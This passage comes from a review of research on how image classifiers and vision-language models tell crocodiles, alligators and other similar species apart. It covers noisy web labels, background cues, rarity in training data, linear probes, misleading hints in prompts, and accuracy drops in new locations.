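They then retrained the network on CIFAR-100 without the training pictures from these pairs, at most 1,015 of the 50,000. Accuracy on the pairs' 888 test pictures fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.5 points, nearly all of it because of those 888 pictures. The removed pictures had therefore helped the network almost exclusively with a few similar test pictures, as the theory predicts.

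Some caution is needed about the size of the drop, because the researchers selected the 888 for their dependence on the pictures in question. The strongest pairs, less than a fifth of the total, were nearly always near-duplicates or pictures from the same series. A network that recognises a crocodile because it has already seen such a picture has not learned much about crocodiles. Most of the weaker pairs showed different scenes that looked alike, which is better evidence for the theory. The researchers also chose pictures by how much the network had memorised them, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the value of rare animals or poses.

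In a further test, the researchers kept the encoder fixed and retrained only the final layer. Just 38 pictures then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained the whole network. Most of the memorising evidently happens in the encoder. The fixed encoder had already trained on all the pictures, so it had probably placed the unusual ones close to others of their class.

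### Training on unfiltered web pictures

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition*, Krause, Sapp and colleagues (2015) got good results from labels that nobody had checked, even though wrong labels ought to hurt most when categories look alike. They searched Google Images for each category name and used all the images returned except those that resembled images in the test sets. They trained the same type of network on these images and on existing collections with checked labels.

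| Test set | Trained on checked labels | Trained on all search results | Trained on filtered search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 84.4% | 87.7% | 89.0% |
| 500 bird species | 78.2% | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| 100 aircraft types | 88.1% | 90.7% | 91.1% |
| 120 dog breeds | 80.6% | 78.5% | 78.4% |

The filter removed any picture that came up in searches for more than one category. Even without the filter, classifiers trained on the search results did better than those trained on the checked labels on two of the four test sets, and came within about two points of them on the other two.

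The amount of data changed along with the quality of the labels. The checked collection for the 200 bird species has 5,994 training pictures, about 30 per species, while a search can return up to 800 per species. Krause and colleagues estimate that one web picture of these birds was about half as useful as one with a checked label, so the web pictures gave better results because there were many more of them. One comparison on dogs used the same number of pictures from each source. Training on a set whose labels people had checked gave a score of 78.8%, against 78.4% for the filtered search results. The two sets came from different websites, but the similar scores suggest that the errors in the dog search results did little harm.

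These results are consistent with systematic errors being harmful, because most of the wrong labels were probably of a kind that does little harm. In a sample of the butterfly and moth results, 34% of the pictures showed no butterfly or moth, and the other searches had lower rates. Such pictures, which might show a map of the animal's range or a printed T-shirt, waste training time but don't teach a network to mistake one species for another, and the test contains no pictures like them. Krause and colleagues used a classifier, rather than an expert count, to estimate how often pictures showed the wrong species. The estimate suggested moderately more confusion between species than in the checked collection.

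Suppose a search for "crocodile" returns 70 crocodiles, 20 alligators and 10 handbags, and a search for "alligator" returns 85 alligators, 5 crocodiles and 10 cartoons. Then 85 of the 105 alligators and 70 of the 75 crocodiles have the right label. A network that learns the most common label for each kind of picture will name both animals correctly, although 45 of the 200 labels are wrong.

Now suppose that 24 of the 105 alligators are hatchlings, and 16 of these came from the search for "crocodile". The totals are the same as before, but two thirds of the hatchling alligators are now labeled "crocodile", and the network will learn to call them that. Collecting ten times as many pictures would give 160 wrong labels out of 240, the same proportion. The filter would help only if those pictures also came up in the search for "alligator". Test sets with checked labels, such as those Krause and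 colleagues used, would at least reveal the mistakes.

Their experiment shows that a fine-grained classifier can tolerate many wrong labels, but they did not compare scattered errors with an equal number of systematic ones. They chose their search terms well, using scientific names for birds and butterflies. People who write "Crocodylus acutus" under a photograph are probably less likely to mistake an alligator for a crocodile than people who write "croc".

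Training on more species first also helped with birds. Krause and colleagues trained a network on search results for 10,982 bird species, then trained it further on the filtered results for the species in the test. This raised accuracy from 89.0% to 91.9% on the 200-species test and from 78.2% to 82.8% on the 500-species test. The same approach did not raise accuracy on 409 types of aircraft or 515 categories of dog. Training on all 26 crocodilians might therefore do little to improve accuracy on the two in ImageNet, although training on other reptiles might help.

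### Could habitat mislead a classifier about crocodiles?

The background experiments suggest that habitat could act as a spurious cue for telling crocodiles from alligators. A network trained mostly on images of crocodiles on African riverbanks and alligators beside golf courses would then do worst on animals in unexpected places, such as a crocodile on a Florida lawn.

Salient ImageNet, a University of Maryland website on which people describe what an image classifier's features respond to, provides some weak evidence. All five annotators who examined a feature linked to "American alligator" wrote that it focused on the water around the animal. But crocodile photographs also contain plenty of water, so the feature may not help a network choose between the two. The annotators also described only where the feature responds, which doesn't show that different water would change the network's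 answer.

A background swap could settle the question. Researchers would take expert-labelled photographs of both species, cut out each animal and paste it onto several backgrounds:

- **A background from another photograph of the same species.** Any loss here comes from the cutting and pasting.
- **A background from a photograph of the other species.** Any further loss comes from the scenery.
- **A plain background.** This shows how well the network does with the animal alone. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses black, white and random noise for this purpose in a study of other objects.

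The main result comes from the second kind of background. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) makes the same kind of swap with Waterbirds, replacing land with water and water with land without changing any of the bird's pixels. It avoids black or blurred backgrounds for this step because they weren't in the training data and could cause errors themselves.

If habitat misleads the network, its answer will change from alligator to crocodile more often when an alligator is moved to a crocodile background than when it is moved to another alligator background, and the reverse will hold for crocodiles. Comparing each animal with itself keeps the sample size manageable. If changing the background altered the answer for a tenth of the animals and lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points, about 400 animals of each species would be enough to measure that loss to within 3 points.

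This would show whether an existing network uses habitat, but not whether it learned to do so from its training set. To test that, researchers could follow Waterbirds and train two copies of a network on the same cut-out animals. In the first copy's training images, 95% of each species would appear in its usual scenery, and in the second's, only half would. If the training set is the cause, swapping the scenery should reduce accuracy a lot in the first network and hardly at all in the second.

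Floating animals would be difficult to cut out and paste onto new backgrounds, because little of the animal shows above the surface and a cut along the waterline could look wrong on any of them. Photographs from southern Florida, or from zoos that keep both species in similar enclosures, could replace the pasted pictures.

Even if the test showed that habitat matters, using it would not always be a mistake. A mangrove creek does make a crocodile more likely, and Xiao and colleagues point out that people also rely on the surroundings when an object is blurred or distorted. Habitat becomes a problem when it outweighs a clearly visible jaw, or when the network is used where the usual pairing of species and habitat does not hold. There seems to be no published background-swap test of crocodiles against alligators, though a little-known one may exist.

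## Tests of models that combine vision and language

A vision-language model can misname a crocodile even when its vision encoder has detected the snout and tooth that distinguish it from an alligator. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) compared such models with their vision encoders on pictures of flowers, pets, food and ImageNet classes. Molmo, an open model from 2024, chose the right name 68.4% of the time, while its vision encoder, used with its original CLIP text encoder, reached 86.7%.

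The extra errors can arise at several points. The encoder may fail to record a detail, such as a visible tooth, in its features. If the features do record the tooth, the connector may lose that information before it reaches the language model, or the language model may not associate the tooth with the word "crocodile". If a species' name rarely accompanied a picture in training, the model had little chance to learn the association. A better encoder would help when the tooth is missed, but learning a missing association requires more training pictures with the right name attached.

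### Five names for each picture

Ghosh and colleagues tested 15 open models with 7 to 13 billion weights, most of them from 2023 and 2024. Each question showed a picture and offered five names. For flowers, pets and food, the four wrong names were the ones a separate CLIP-style model rated closest to the picture. For ImageNet, the researchers used earlier models' mistakes to find 5,457 pictures with plausible wrong names. A question about an American alligator would probably have "African crocodile" among its options.

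With the wrong names chosen this way, the questions stayed hard. One version of CLIP identified 75.2% of the flowers when choosing among all 102 kinds, and only 78.3% when choosing among five.

The best of the 15 models, Qwen2-VL, scored 87.9%, which was 4.6 points below its own encoder. Scores on general tests, which ask about charts, documents and everyday scenes, did not predict these results well. CogVLM and a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA both averaged about 48% on eight general tests, but on the five-name questions CogVLM scored 77.3% and LLaVA 58.1%.

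Ghosh and colleagues ran 22 experiments to find out what made the difference. They varied the parts of a LLaVA-style model and its two training stages, the first on captions and the second on questions and answers. The table shows one series of changes, each added to the one before.

| Version | Five-name questions, average | Flowers | Pets | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on captions | 52.8% | 46.1% | 40.4% | 39.3% |
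| Connector trained on captions | 57.9% | 50.0% | 45.3% | 41.2% |
| Better language model | 63.0% | 46.9% | 56.6% | 48.3% |
| Better encoder | 68.0% | 54.1% | 59.1% | 49.5% |
| Language model also trained on captions | 73.4% | 60.7% | 67.3% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2-VL, for comparison | 87.9% | 82.3% | 91.0% | 62.4% |

On average across several such series, the better language model added 7.5 points on the five-name questions and about as much on the general tests. The better encoder added 4.5 points on the five-name questions but only 1.2 on the general tests. Its full gain appeared only when training included the caption stage. Developers often freeze the language model's weights during that stage and train only the connector. Unfreezing them added 5.5 points on the five-name questions and barely changed the general scores.

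These averages combine subjects with very different results. In the series above, the better language model raised the score on pets by 11 points and lowered the score on flowers by 3. These figures don't show whether it would raise or lower the score on crocodilians.

More detailed captions made little difference. The usual captions came from the web and averaged about 10 words, while captions that people dictated averaged 169. With the language model unfrozen, the short captions gave 73.4% and the long ones 72.3%. This may be because a caption can describe a reptile's pose, the mud and the light at length without naming the species.

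The changes accounted for only part of Qwen2-VL's lead. When Ghosh and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL the same second-stage training as their own model, it still scored 85.5%, 12 points above their best version. They suspect that the amount of data explains most of the remaining gap. Their caption stage used fewer than a million pictures, or at most about 400 million tokens (the small pieces into which a model divides its input), while Qwen2-VL's developers report using 1.4 trillion. The researchers lacked the resources to test this at that scale.

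### From "bird" to "Laysan albatross"

A model's performance also depends on how specific the name has to be. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces FG-BMK, a set of 1.01 million questions about 280,000 images from 13 existing collections. The subjects include birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and skin diseases.

The researchers used a collection of pictures of 200 bird species and asked about each picture at several levels of the zoological hierarchy. InternVL3, an open model with about 7 billion weights, was right about 99% of the time when it only had to tell a bird from an insect or another class of animal. On multiple-choice questions about the genus, such as albatross or gull, it was right about 90% of the time. When all the options were species of one genus, such as the black-footed and the Laysan albatross, its accuracy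 fell to about 60%. Its accuracy was similar on yes-or-no questions about the species, where guessing would give 50%.

Crocodiles and alligators belong to different genera, so telling them apart is one of the easier questions on this scale. However, they look much more alike than many birds from different genera, such as albatrosses and hummingbirds. The American crocodile and the Nile crocodile share a genus, so telling them apart is the hardest kind of question.

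Yu and colleagues also tested larger commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The accuracy of every model fell as the names became more specific, and at the most specific level, all of them did poorly on closely related species.

A person who has forgotten an animal's name can find it by checking one feature at a time against an identification key. Yu and colleagues tested whether models can describe such features in birds. For example, they asked about the shape of the bill and offered every shape on the dataset's list as a possible answer.

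| Feature of the bird | InternVL3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill length | 71.0% | 71.8% | 86.0% |
| Bill shape | 37.6% | 61.6% | 65.7% |
| Overall shape | 52.4% | 68.2% | 60.6% |
| Tail shape | 10.4% | 32.1% | 23.5% |
| Patterns, average | 50.1% | 56.1% | 65.0% |
| Colours, average | 47.4% | 47.2% | 61.2% |

A bird's bill is the nearest parallel in this test to a crocodile's snout. The newer Gemini model was clearly better than its predecessor at judging the bill's length and slightly better at judging its shape, but it did worse on the bird's overall shape and tail. Scores for different features are not strictly comparable, because some features have more possible answers than others. Crowd workers supplied the feature labels, so some answers marked wrong may be reasonable.

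General-purpose models are also less accurate than specialised ones. After further training on each collection, the vision-language models in FG-BMK named 85.6% of the birds and 66.2% of the aircraft types, compared with 93.1% and 95.4% for the best specialised systems.

### When the features contain the answer

Researchers can use a linear probe to look for where a model fails. They freeze the model and train a simple classifier, like the last step of an ordinary image classifier, on the features from one of the model's layers. If the probe identifies the species correctly and the model does not, the features contained the necessary information, but the model failed to turn it into a name.

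In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) probed LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model with a CLIP encoder. The table shows how often different methods identified the correct ImageNet class.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| LLaVA writes a reply without seeing a list of classes | 22.8% |
| Researchers pick the class name to which LLaVA gives the highest adjusted probability | 47.6% |
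| Probe on LLaVA's last layer | 77.1% |
| Probe on the encoder | 85.2% |
| LLaVA writes a reply after its connector has trained on ImageNet | 85.7% |

The first score was low partly because the marking was strict. A reply counted as correct only if it contained the class's name, so "an alligator" would be marked wrong for a picture labelled "American alligator". Comparing the probabilities of the class names removes that problem. The researchers also adjusted these probabilities for how probable each name was under the model without the picture. This adjustment alone raised accuracy from 35.3% to 47.6%.

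The probes had an advantage over LLaVA because they were trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs and LLaVA was not. CLIP was not trained on them either, yet it identified 74.8% of the pictures with the same encoder. Most of LLaVA's errors must therefore arise after the encoder.

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained only the small connector between the encoder and the language model, and this closed the gap. The encoder had therefore already captured the details and the language model could already produce the names, but LLaVA lacked training in connecting the two.

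FG-BMK extends the comparison to other subjects. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL, another open model with about 7 billion weights:

| Pictures | Classes the probe chose from | Probe | Multiple choice | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 85.6% | 74.0% | 71.5% |
| Dogs | 120 | 79.1% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| Aircraft, ordinary photographs | 100 | 62.1% | 94.8% | 89.6% |
| Aircraft, seen from above | 27 | 93.2% | 70.1% | 65.1% |
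| Skin diseases | 48 | 70.9% | 60.8% | 60.1% |

For aircraft seen from above, the probe beat the model by more than 20 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that in specialised subjects the model's difficulty is in connecting the features with the right term, probably because such terms are scarce in its training data. Further training on these subjects improved the answers substantially, which fits that explanation.

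The results for birds, which are closer to crocodilians, support the same conclusion. The probe scored well above the multiple-choice score, even though it had to find the right species among all 200 and the multiple-choice questions offered only species from one genus. Limiting the probe to those same options could not have lowered its score on a given picture.

For dogs and ordinary aircraft, where the probe did worse than the model, Yu and colleagues instead blame the features for not separating the classes well enough. That conclusion is doubtful. The probe had to choose among 100 aircraft types, whereas the model chose from the options listed in the question, probably far fewer. A model also could not pick the right aircraft 95% of the time if its encoder had missed the relevant details, unless it could infer the answer from the wording of the options. A simple probe may be a poor way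 to extract those details.

The connector can lose details as well. Yu and colleagues trained probes on LLaVA's features from before and after the connector. Across five collections, accuracy fell by an average of 3.4 points, and on birds it fell from 79.8% to 73.2%. They suspect that this is partly due to vague captions, such as "a small brown bird drinking water from a puddle". If the captions call every crocodilian a reptile, training does not reward the connector for preserving information about the fourth tooth. When they retrained the connector on captions that named the exact category, accuracy on birds recovered to 75.1%, and accuracy on dogs rose from 78.1% to 80.7%, close to the 81.2% measured before the connector.

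A larger encoder is not necessarily better. DINOv2 is an encoder trained on 142 million selected images without captions. Features from its large version gave only 0.6 points more accuracy than those from the base version, and the giant version added another 0.3. The features were at least as good as those of an encoder trained on more than 2 billion image-text pairs from the web. When Ghosh and colleagues swapped encoders, they changed the size, input resolution and training data all at once, so the gain of 4.5 points may have come more from the data than from the size.

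Some models can draw pictures as well as interpret them. Yu and colleagues asked such models to draw particular bird species, then used probes to identify the birds in the drawings. For a model called BAGEL, the probe recognised 82.4% of the birds in real photographs but only 36.6% of those in the model's own drawings. BAGEL's features could separate the species, but the model did not reliably draw the right markings when given a species name. This may not explain the whole difference, because a probe trained on photographs may also be less accurate on generated images.

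Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 13 billion weights or fewer. Researchers need a model's internal features to train a probe, and the companies behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini do not release them. The decline from genus to species also appears in these commercial models, but outside researchers cannot check whether it has the same cause.

### How often a name appears in training

To find the cause of LLaVA's missing links, Zhang and colleagues counted how often each ImageNet class name occurred in its public training data. LLaVA was right on 82.7% of the pictures from classes with more than 10,000 mentions, and on 3.0% of those from classes with fewer than 10. The rank correlation between mentions and accuracy was 0.76, where 1 would mean that both ranked the classes in the same order.

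Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects and animals, from standard tests and counted how often each appeared in five collections of captioned images, the largest with about 400 million. An image counted towards a concept only if the concept appeared in the caption and an automatic tagger found it in the picture. They then compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

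In every comparison, performance rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the count. For a classifier, that means

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

Suppose a is −10 and b is 15, both in percentage points. The table shows what happens as the number of captioned pictures of a species grows.

| Captioned pictures | Accuracy | Extra pictures for each point gained since the row above |
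|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | |
| 1,000 | 35% | 60 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 600 |
| 100,000 | 65% | 6,000 |

Each gain of 15 points requires ten times as many pictures, so doubling the number of pictures adds about 4.5 points, whether that takes 100 new pictures or 100,000. Udandarao and colleagues describe this pattern as linear improvements needing exponentially more data.

If the American alligator had 10,000 pictures and the rare Philippine crocodile had 100, the model would recognise 50% of the alligators and 20% of the crocodiles. Adding 900 pictures of each would raise accuracy by 15 percentage points for the crocodile but only about half a point for the alligator. A developer with a limited budget would therefore gain most from pictures of the rarest species. The trend cannot continue indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. It also describes averages over groups of concepts with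 similar picture counts, so a single species may lie well above or below it.

Collecting more of the web would not fill the gaps quickly, because more than two thirds of the concepts hardly appeared in the collections. The collections also tended to lack the same concepts, even though their creators gathered and filtered them differently. Captions add to the shortage. In 5% to 36% of the image-caption pairs, depending on the collection, the picture and the caption had no concept in common. In one collection, CC-3M, the creators also removed proper nouns from the captions. LLaVA's caption stage uses part of CC-3M, so a photographer's "Nile crocodile" might have reached the model as "crocodile".

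To test models on rare concepts, Udandarao and colleagues chose the 290 that appeared least often across the collections, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They gathered 130,000 pictures of them and checked the labels by hand. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on these pictures than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for the more powerful models.

### Does rarity cause the errors?

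A correlation between mentions and accuracy does not prove that more mentions would help, because rare concepts may be harder to recognise. The tropical kingbird resembles several other kingbirds, while a common concept such as "pizza" has few lookalikes, so a model might do worse on the kingbird even if it were trained on equal numbers of pictures of each.

Udandarao and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. The first was that frequent concepts have an advantage because the training data contain near-copies of the test pictures. The researchers removed the 50 million images most similar to the tests from a collection of 200 million and trained a model on the rest. Its accuracy dropped substantially, but the relation with frequency remained. The second was that the relation depends on some peculiarity of the web, but it also held for models trained on 30 million artificial images and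 captions with a different mix of concepts. A direct test of cause would change how often a particular concept appeared and keep everything else the same, which neither experiment did.

Zhang and colleagues tested LLaVA's image encoder as part of CLIP and found that it did no worse on classes that LLaVA's training data rarely mentioned, so those classes were not harder to recognise by sight. When they trained LLaVA further on ImageNet, where most classes have similar numbers of pictures, the correlation between how often a class was mentioned and LLaVA's accuracy on it disappeared. Because this experiment changed the training data instead of only measuring a correlation, it makes a shortage of examples the most likely cause of LLaVA's low scores.

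Ordinary captions also worked as added training examples. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA on captions that contained the right name, such as "A guinea pig playing in the grass", and its accuracy on flowers rose from 5.9% to 92.0%. Training on questions that asked directly for the name raised it to 97.6%.

Yu and colleagues tried a similar remedy on birds. They asked LLaVA yes-or-no questions about each species, half with the right name and half with the name of another bird. Accuracy was nearly 90% for some species and about 30% for others. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a score of 30% means the model answered "yes" to the wrong name more often than to the right one. After further training on equal numbers of pictures of every species, the model did well on all of them.

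Yu and colleagues conclude that the unevenness came from the data, not from some species being harder to learn. But the extra training both balanced the species and gave the model many more examples of each. Training a model on the same number of unbalanced examples would show whether the balance mattered.

Yu and colleagues found that the bird species were almost absent from the picture data used to train LLaVA, so the number of mentions there cannot explain why it did better on some species than on others. They attribute the differences to what the language model had earlier learned from text, but they did not count the species in that text. The encoder's training on captions could also have favoured some birds.

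In a direct test on crocodilians, researchers could randomly assign each species in a set 10, 100 or 1,000 captioned pictures, train a model on them, and repeat the procedure with new assignments. Rarity in the training data would be the cause of errors if accuracy depended on the number of pictures regardless of species, while appearance would be the cause if the same species did badly every time.

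Training a model on classification examples alone can weaken its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate questions from Wikipedia pages about ImageNet's classes, such as where an animal comes from. The final set has 2,000 questions, all of which GPT-4 could answer when given the object's name but could not guess without it. Training on ImageNet together with LLaVA's original data raised LLaVA's score on these questions by 11.8 points to 49.8%, not far below the 55.9% it scored when told the object's name. Training on ImageNet alone gave only 30.6%, because the model lost some of its ability to answer questions. Yu and colleagues saw the same problem in an InternVL model. Extra training on fine-grained categories alone cut its score on questions about documents from 42.4% to 20.4%, while a mixture of general and fine-grained examples kept it at 41.1% and taught the bird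 species equally well.

### When the question suggests a wrong name

A mistaken remark in the question can also change a vision-language model's answer. Yu and colleagues tested this by adding sentences such as "the bird in the image seems to be a black-footed albatross" to questions about other birds. For comparison, they blurred the pictures. The table shows the results for birds, with the strongest blur they used.

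| Model and type of question | Original | Strong blur | Misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, yes or no | 71.5% | 65.6% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, multiple choice | 74.0% | 64.3% | 63.0% |
| InternVL3, yes or no | 62.5% | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| InternVL3, multiple choice | 61.2% | 55.5% | 51.7% |

On yes-or-no questions, the misleading sentence reduced accuracy far more than the blur did, and it pushed both models below the 50% expected from guessing. Yu and colleagues conclude that text can override visual evidence more effectively than changes to the picture can. They suggest that blurring only weakens the evidence, while a sentence gives an answer directly to the part of the model that writes the reply.

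Their multiple-choice results support a narrower claim. The sentence and the blur lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on birds by similar amounts, but on dogs the sentence lowered it by only 4 points and the blur by 14. The strength of a blur and the strength of a hint also have no common scale, so any comparison depends on which blur and which sentence the researchers chose.

Yu and colleagues think that a list of options helps because it always includes the right answer and lets the model compare the names. If so, "Is this a crocodile or an alligator?" is a safer question than "Is this a crocodile?", especially when the person asking has just said which animal they think it is. The benefit depends on the model, though. LLaVA-1.5's score on the multiple-choice questions about birds fell from 44.6% to 3.6%, so it adopted the suggested name almost every time.

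The experiment used only false hints. A model that ignored all text would not be misled by them, but it would also lose useful information, such as where the picture was taken. A user's guess about the species is less reliable than a location, because the people most likely to ask are those who cannot tell the two animals apart.

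## What happens with new places and rare species

Most of the tests described so far used photographs from much the same sources as the training pictures. Rangers and tourists also take pictures in places that no training set covered, and sometimes of animals that few people have photographed. Classifiers make more mistakes in new places and on rarely photographed animals. It is hard to say how many more, because the most striking published figures partly reflect how researchers designed their tests.

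### Familiar species at unfamiliar sites

A camera trap is a camera that biologists leave in one spot to take pictures whenever it senses heat or movement. The background hardly changes between pictures, and no photographer picks the moment or the angle. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used pictures from such cameras to measure how a change of place affects a classifier.

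"Recognition in Terra Incognita" used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest, with the animals sorted into 15 classes such as bobcat, coyote and "bird". The study trained a convolutional network on pictures from ten sites, then tested it on pictures taken at those sites on other days and on pictures from nine new sites. Because all the sites were in one region, the species and plants were similar across them. The table shows how often the network named the wrong animal.

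| Test pictures | Errors at training sites | Errors at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Whole photograph, most confident answer in each burst | 17.7% | 34.5% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped, most confident answer in each burst | 7.1% | 15.8% |

The network is old and small by current standards, so these percentages do not describe today's systems, but the comparisons still help identify the cause. The overall mix of species was similar at the two sets of sites, so prior shift probably explains little of the loss. Scenery explains some of it, since cropping to the animal halved the errors at new sites. Even with cropped pictures, the network made more than twice as many errors at new sites as at familiar ones.

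A new camera also changes the light, distance and angle, and cropping does not undo these changes. In one case the network classified a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon, with 84% confidence. A classifier trained on crocodiles photographed from low riverbanks could make similar errors on images from a bridge camera, which show the snout from above and hide the teeth.

More pictures from the same sites hardly helped. With a quarter of the available pictures from each training site, the network correctly identified 80.6% of the animals in cropped pictures from new sites, and with all of them it identified 83.4%. Training on ten sites was no better than training on two or three, although Beery and colleagues expected that a much larger number would narrow the gap between familiar and new sites. They estimated that the network needed about 10,000 pictures of a species to do as well at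 new sites as it did at familiar ones with 500. That estimate is rough because it comes from fitted lines that explained only about a quarter of the variation between species.

Finding an animal in the picture was easier than naming it. A separate program that only drew a box around each animal scored about 77% at familiar sites and 71% at new ones, and the difference nearly disappeared when it used a whole burst of pictures.

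Later tests changed more than the location. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) used a new region with partly different species, and *WildIng* (2026) combines pictures from the African savanna and the American Southwest.

### Can a test score carry over?

In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue that biologists rely too much on published accuracy scores. Developers usually test a model on pictures held back from their own collection, so the score predicts accuracy elsewhere only if pictures elsewhere vary in the same ways. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray think this is almost never true for a task such as finding an animal in camera-trap pictures, because distance, angle, background and the other species present can combine in more ways than any test set can cover.

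Their article is an opinion piece without new data. Their most relevant example is a network that other researchers had trained on more than 3 million camera-trap pictures from 18 studies across the United States. It correctly classified about 97% of pictures like those it had trained on, but as few as 36% in other collections from the same region. The 36% is the worst case, so the typical drop was smaller.

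The examples support the claim that a model's score in one setting is a poor guide to its score in another, but not the article's stronger statement that a model has "no ability" to identify things outside the range of pictures in its training set. Beery and colleagues' network still correctly named about four in five cropped animals at sites that were not in its training data.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray recommend that researchers publish their test pictures and offer online tools that let anyone try a model on their own pictures. A park on Florida Bay could then label a few hundred of its own photographs of crocodiles and alligators and measure the model's error rate before relying on it. A test on Amazonian fishes showed that even 100 photographs are enough to reveal a very large drop in accuracy.

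### Fishes from other rivers

Robillard, Trizna and colleagues (2023), in *Application of a deep learning image classifier for identification of Amazonian fishes*, trained a classifier on 3,068 photographs of 33 fish genera from Loreto in Peru. One network blacks out everything except the fish, and a second names the genus. The researchers reported an accuracy of 97.9%, with 12 errors on 596 test pictures. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Fishes of the Amazon* (2024), the model was online "for anyone to use".

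Campos, de Oliveira, de Oliveira Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Well-intentioned initiatives hinder understanding biodiversity conservation*, uploaded 100 photographs of fishes that specialists had identified. The fishes came from other rivers, in Brazil and Bolivia, but all belonged to genera on the classifier's list (21 of its 33). The classifier named 18 correctly. If the 100 photographs were a random sample of such pictures, the true accuracy would lie between about 12% and 27%.

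In most of the 82 mistakes, the classifier confused dissimilar fishes. It got even the order wrong in 54 cases, which is like calling a crocodile a turtle. It got the order right but the family wrong in 16 cases, and only the genus wrong in 12.

Campos and colleagues also uploaded a plain black rectangle. The first network correctly found that 0% of it was fish, but the second still gave *Tyttocharax*, a genus of tiny tetras, a probability of 39%. This is probably because the training pictures of *Tyttocharax* were on average 99.7% black after the background was removed, so blackness had become a spurious cue for the genus.

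Their claim that the classifier did no better than chance is doubtful, because random guessing among 33 genera would be right about 3% of the time, not 18%. They based it on a measure of agreement calculated for 20 raters and 20 subjects, which does not fit a comparison of one classifier with one set of expert names for 100 photographs.

The test also does not show that the change of rivers caused the failure. A genus can include different species in different rivers, but the new photographs also differed in other ways. Some showed fish in a tank or in a person's hand, and others showed preserved specimens. The first network sometimes removed most of the fish along with the background. But faulty masking cannot be the whole explanation, because the classifier identified some of these damaged pictures correctly and got some nearly intact ones wrong.

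Robillard and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that the original paper had not tested use outside the northwestern Amazon. That paper had also advised users to take several photographs until the background could be removed cleanly, which nobody can do with an existing set of pictures.

### GPT-5.2 and 10,000 photographs

A general vision-language model has no fixed list of genera and was probably trained on pictures from all over the world, so it might work better on an unfamiliar river. Paez Salamanca (2026), in *Is conservation AI ready?*, tested one such model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on vertebrates that live in Colombia. He used 10,000 iNaturalist photographs whose identifications the site's volunteers had agreed on. For each photograph, he told the model that the animal was seen in Colombia and asked for its family, genus and species.

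The model identified the exact species in 948 cases (9.5%). The table shows the result for each group of animals and the study's estimate for species with few public photographs.

| Group | Exact species, all pictures | Estimate for species with few photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Reptiles | 18.9% | 10.8% |
| Mammals | 17.2% | 41.0% |
| Birds | 4.5% | 12.4% |
| Fishes | 4.0% | 9.6% |
| Amphibians | 2.6% | 5.8% |
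| All | 9.5% | 22.3% |

Several features of the test lowered the headline figure. One is that the model had to name a species even when it was unsure. It also had to mark its confidence as high, medium or low, and it marked 1,489 answers as low. Leaving those out would raise the accuracy to at most 11.1%, even if all of them were wrong, so forced answers explain little of the result unless one also discards many of the answers marked as medium.

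The requirement for exact names probably matters more. Calling an Orinoco crocodile an American crocodile, which belongs to the same genus, counted as just as wrong as calling it a parrot. Paez Salamanca collected the genus and family for every picture but gives no overall accuracy for either. He reports only how far off the wrong answers were. Among wrongly named pictures, the model still got the family right for 31.2% in the median mammal family but only 1.8% in the median fish family.

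The sampling also gave uncommon animals far more weight than they have in everyday photographs. Each of the five groups supplied 2,000 pictures. Within a group, the program chose one of three orders with equal probability, then a genus within that order. So about a third of the amphibian pictures should show caecilians, limbless and mostly burrowing animals that few people see, and only a third should show frogs. Changing the weights of the five groups could not raise the overall score above 18.9%, the score for reptiles, which was the highest of the five. Giving more weight to commonly photographed species within each group could raise it above that.

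The program drew photographs of each species from its entire range, so some came from a different country than the one named in the prompt, although the species does occur in the named country.

These features do not easily explain the most extreme errors. In the median fish family, 18.8% of the misidentified pictures were labeled as an animal other than a fish, and in the median reptile family, 12.7% were labeled as something other than a reptile. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a much smaller model could tell birds from other classes of animal about 99% of the time. Some iNaturalist photographs are poor, and naming an animal freely is harder than answering a question about its class. Faults in downloading the pictures or matching answers to them could also produce such errors. The paper doesn't report any check by eye of a sample of pictures and answers, which would have ruled this out.

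OpenAI had released newer models by the time the paper appeared. Paez Salamanca repeated the test with models from Anthropic and Google and found similar patterns, but he gives no accuracy figures for those models.

### The crocodilians in the Colombian test

Colombia has crocodiles and caimans but no wild alligators, so the test could not include both crocodiles and alligators. Crocodilians were one of the three reptile orders, so about a third of the 2,000 reptile pictures, or roughly 670, should show them. The paper doesn't report accuracy for the order, only that when the model got a crocodilian species wrong, its answer was often another crocodilian.

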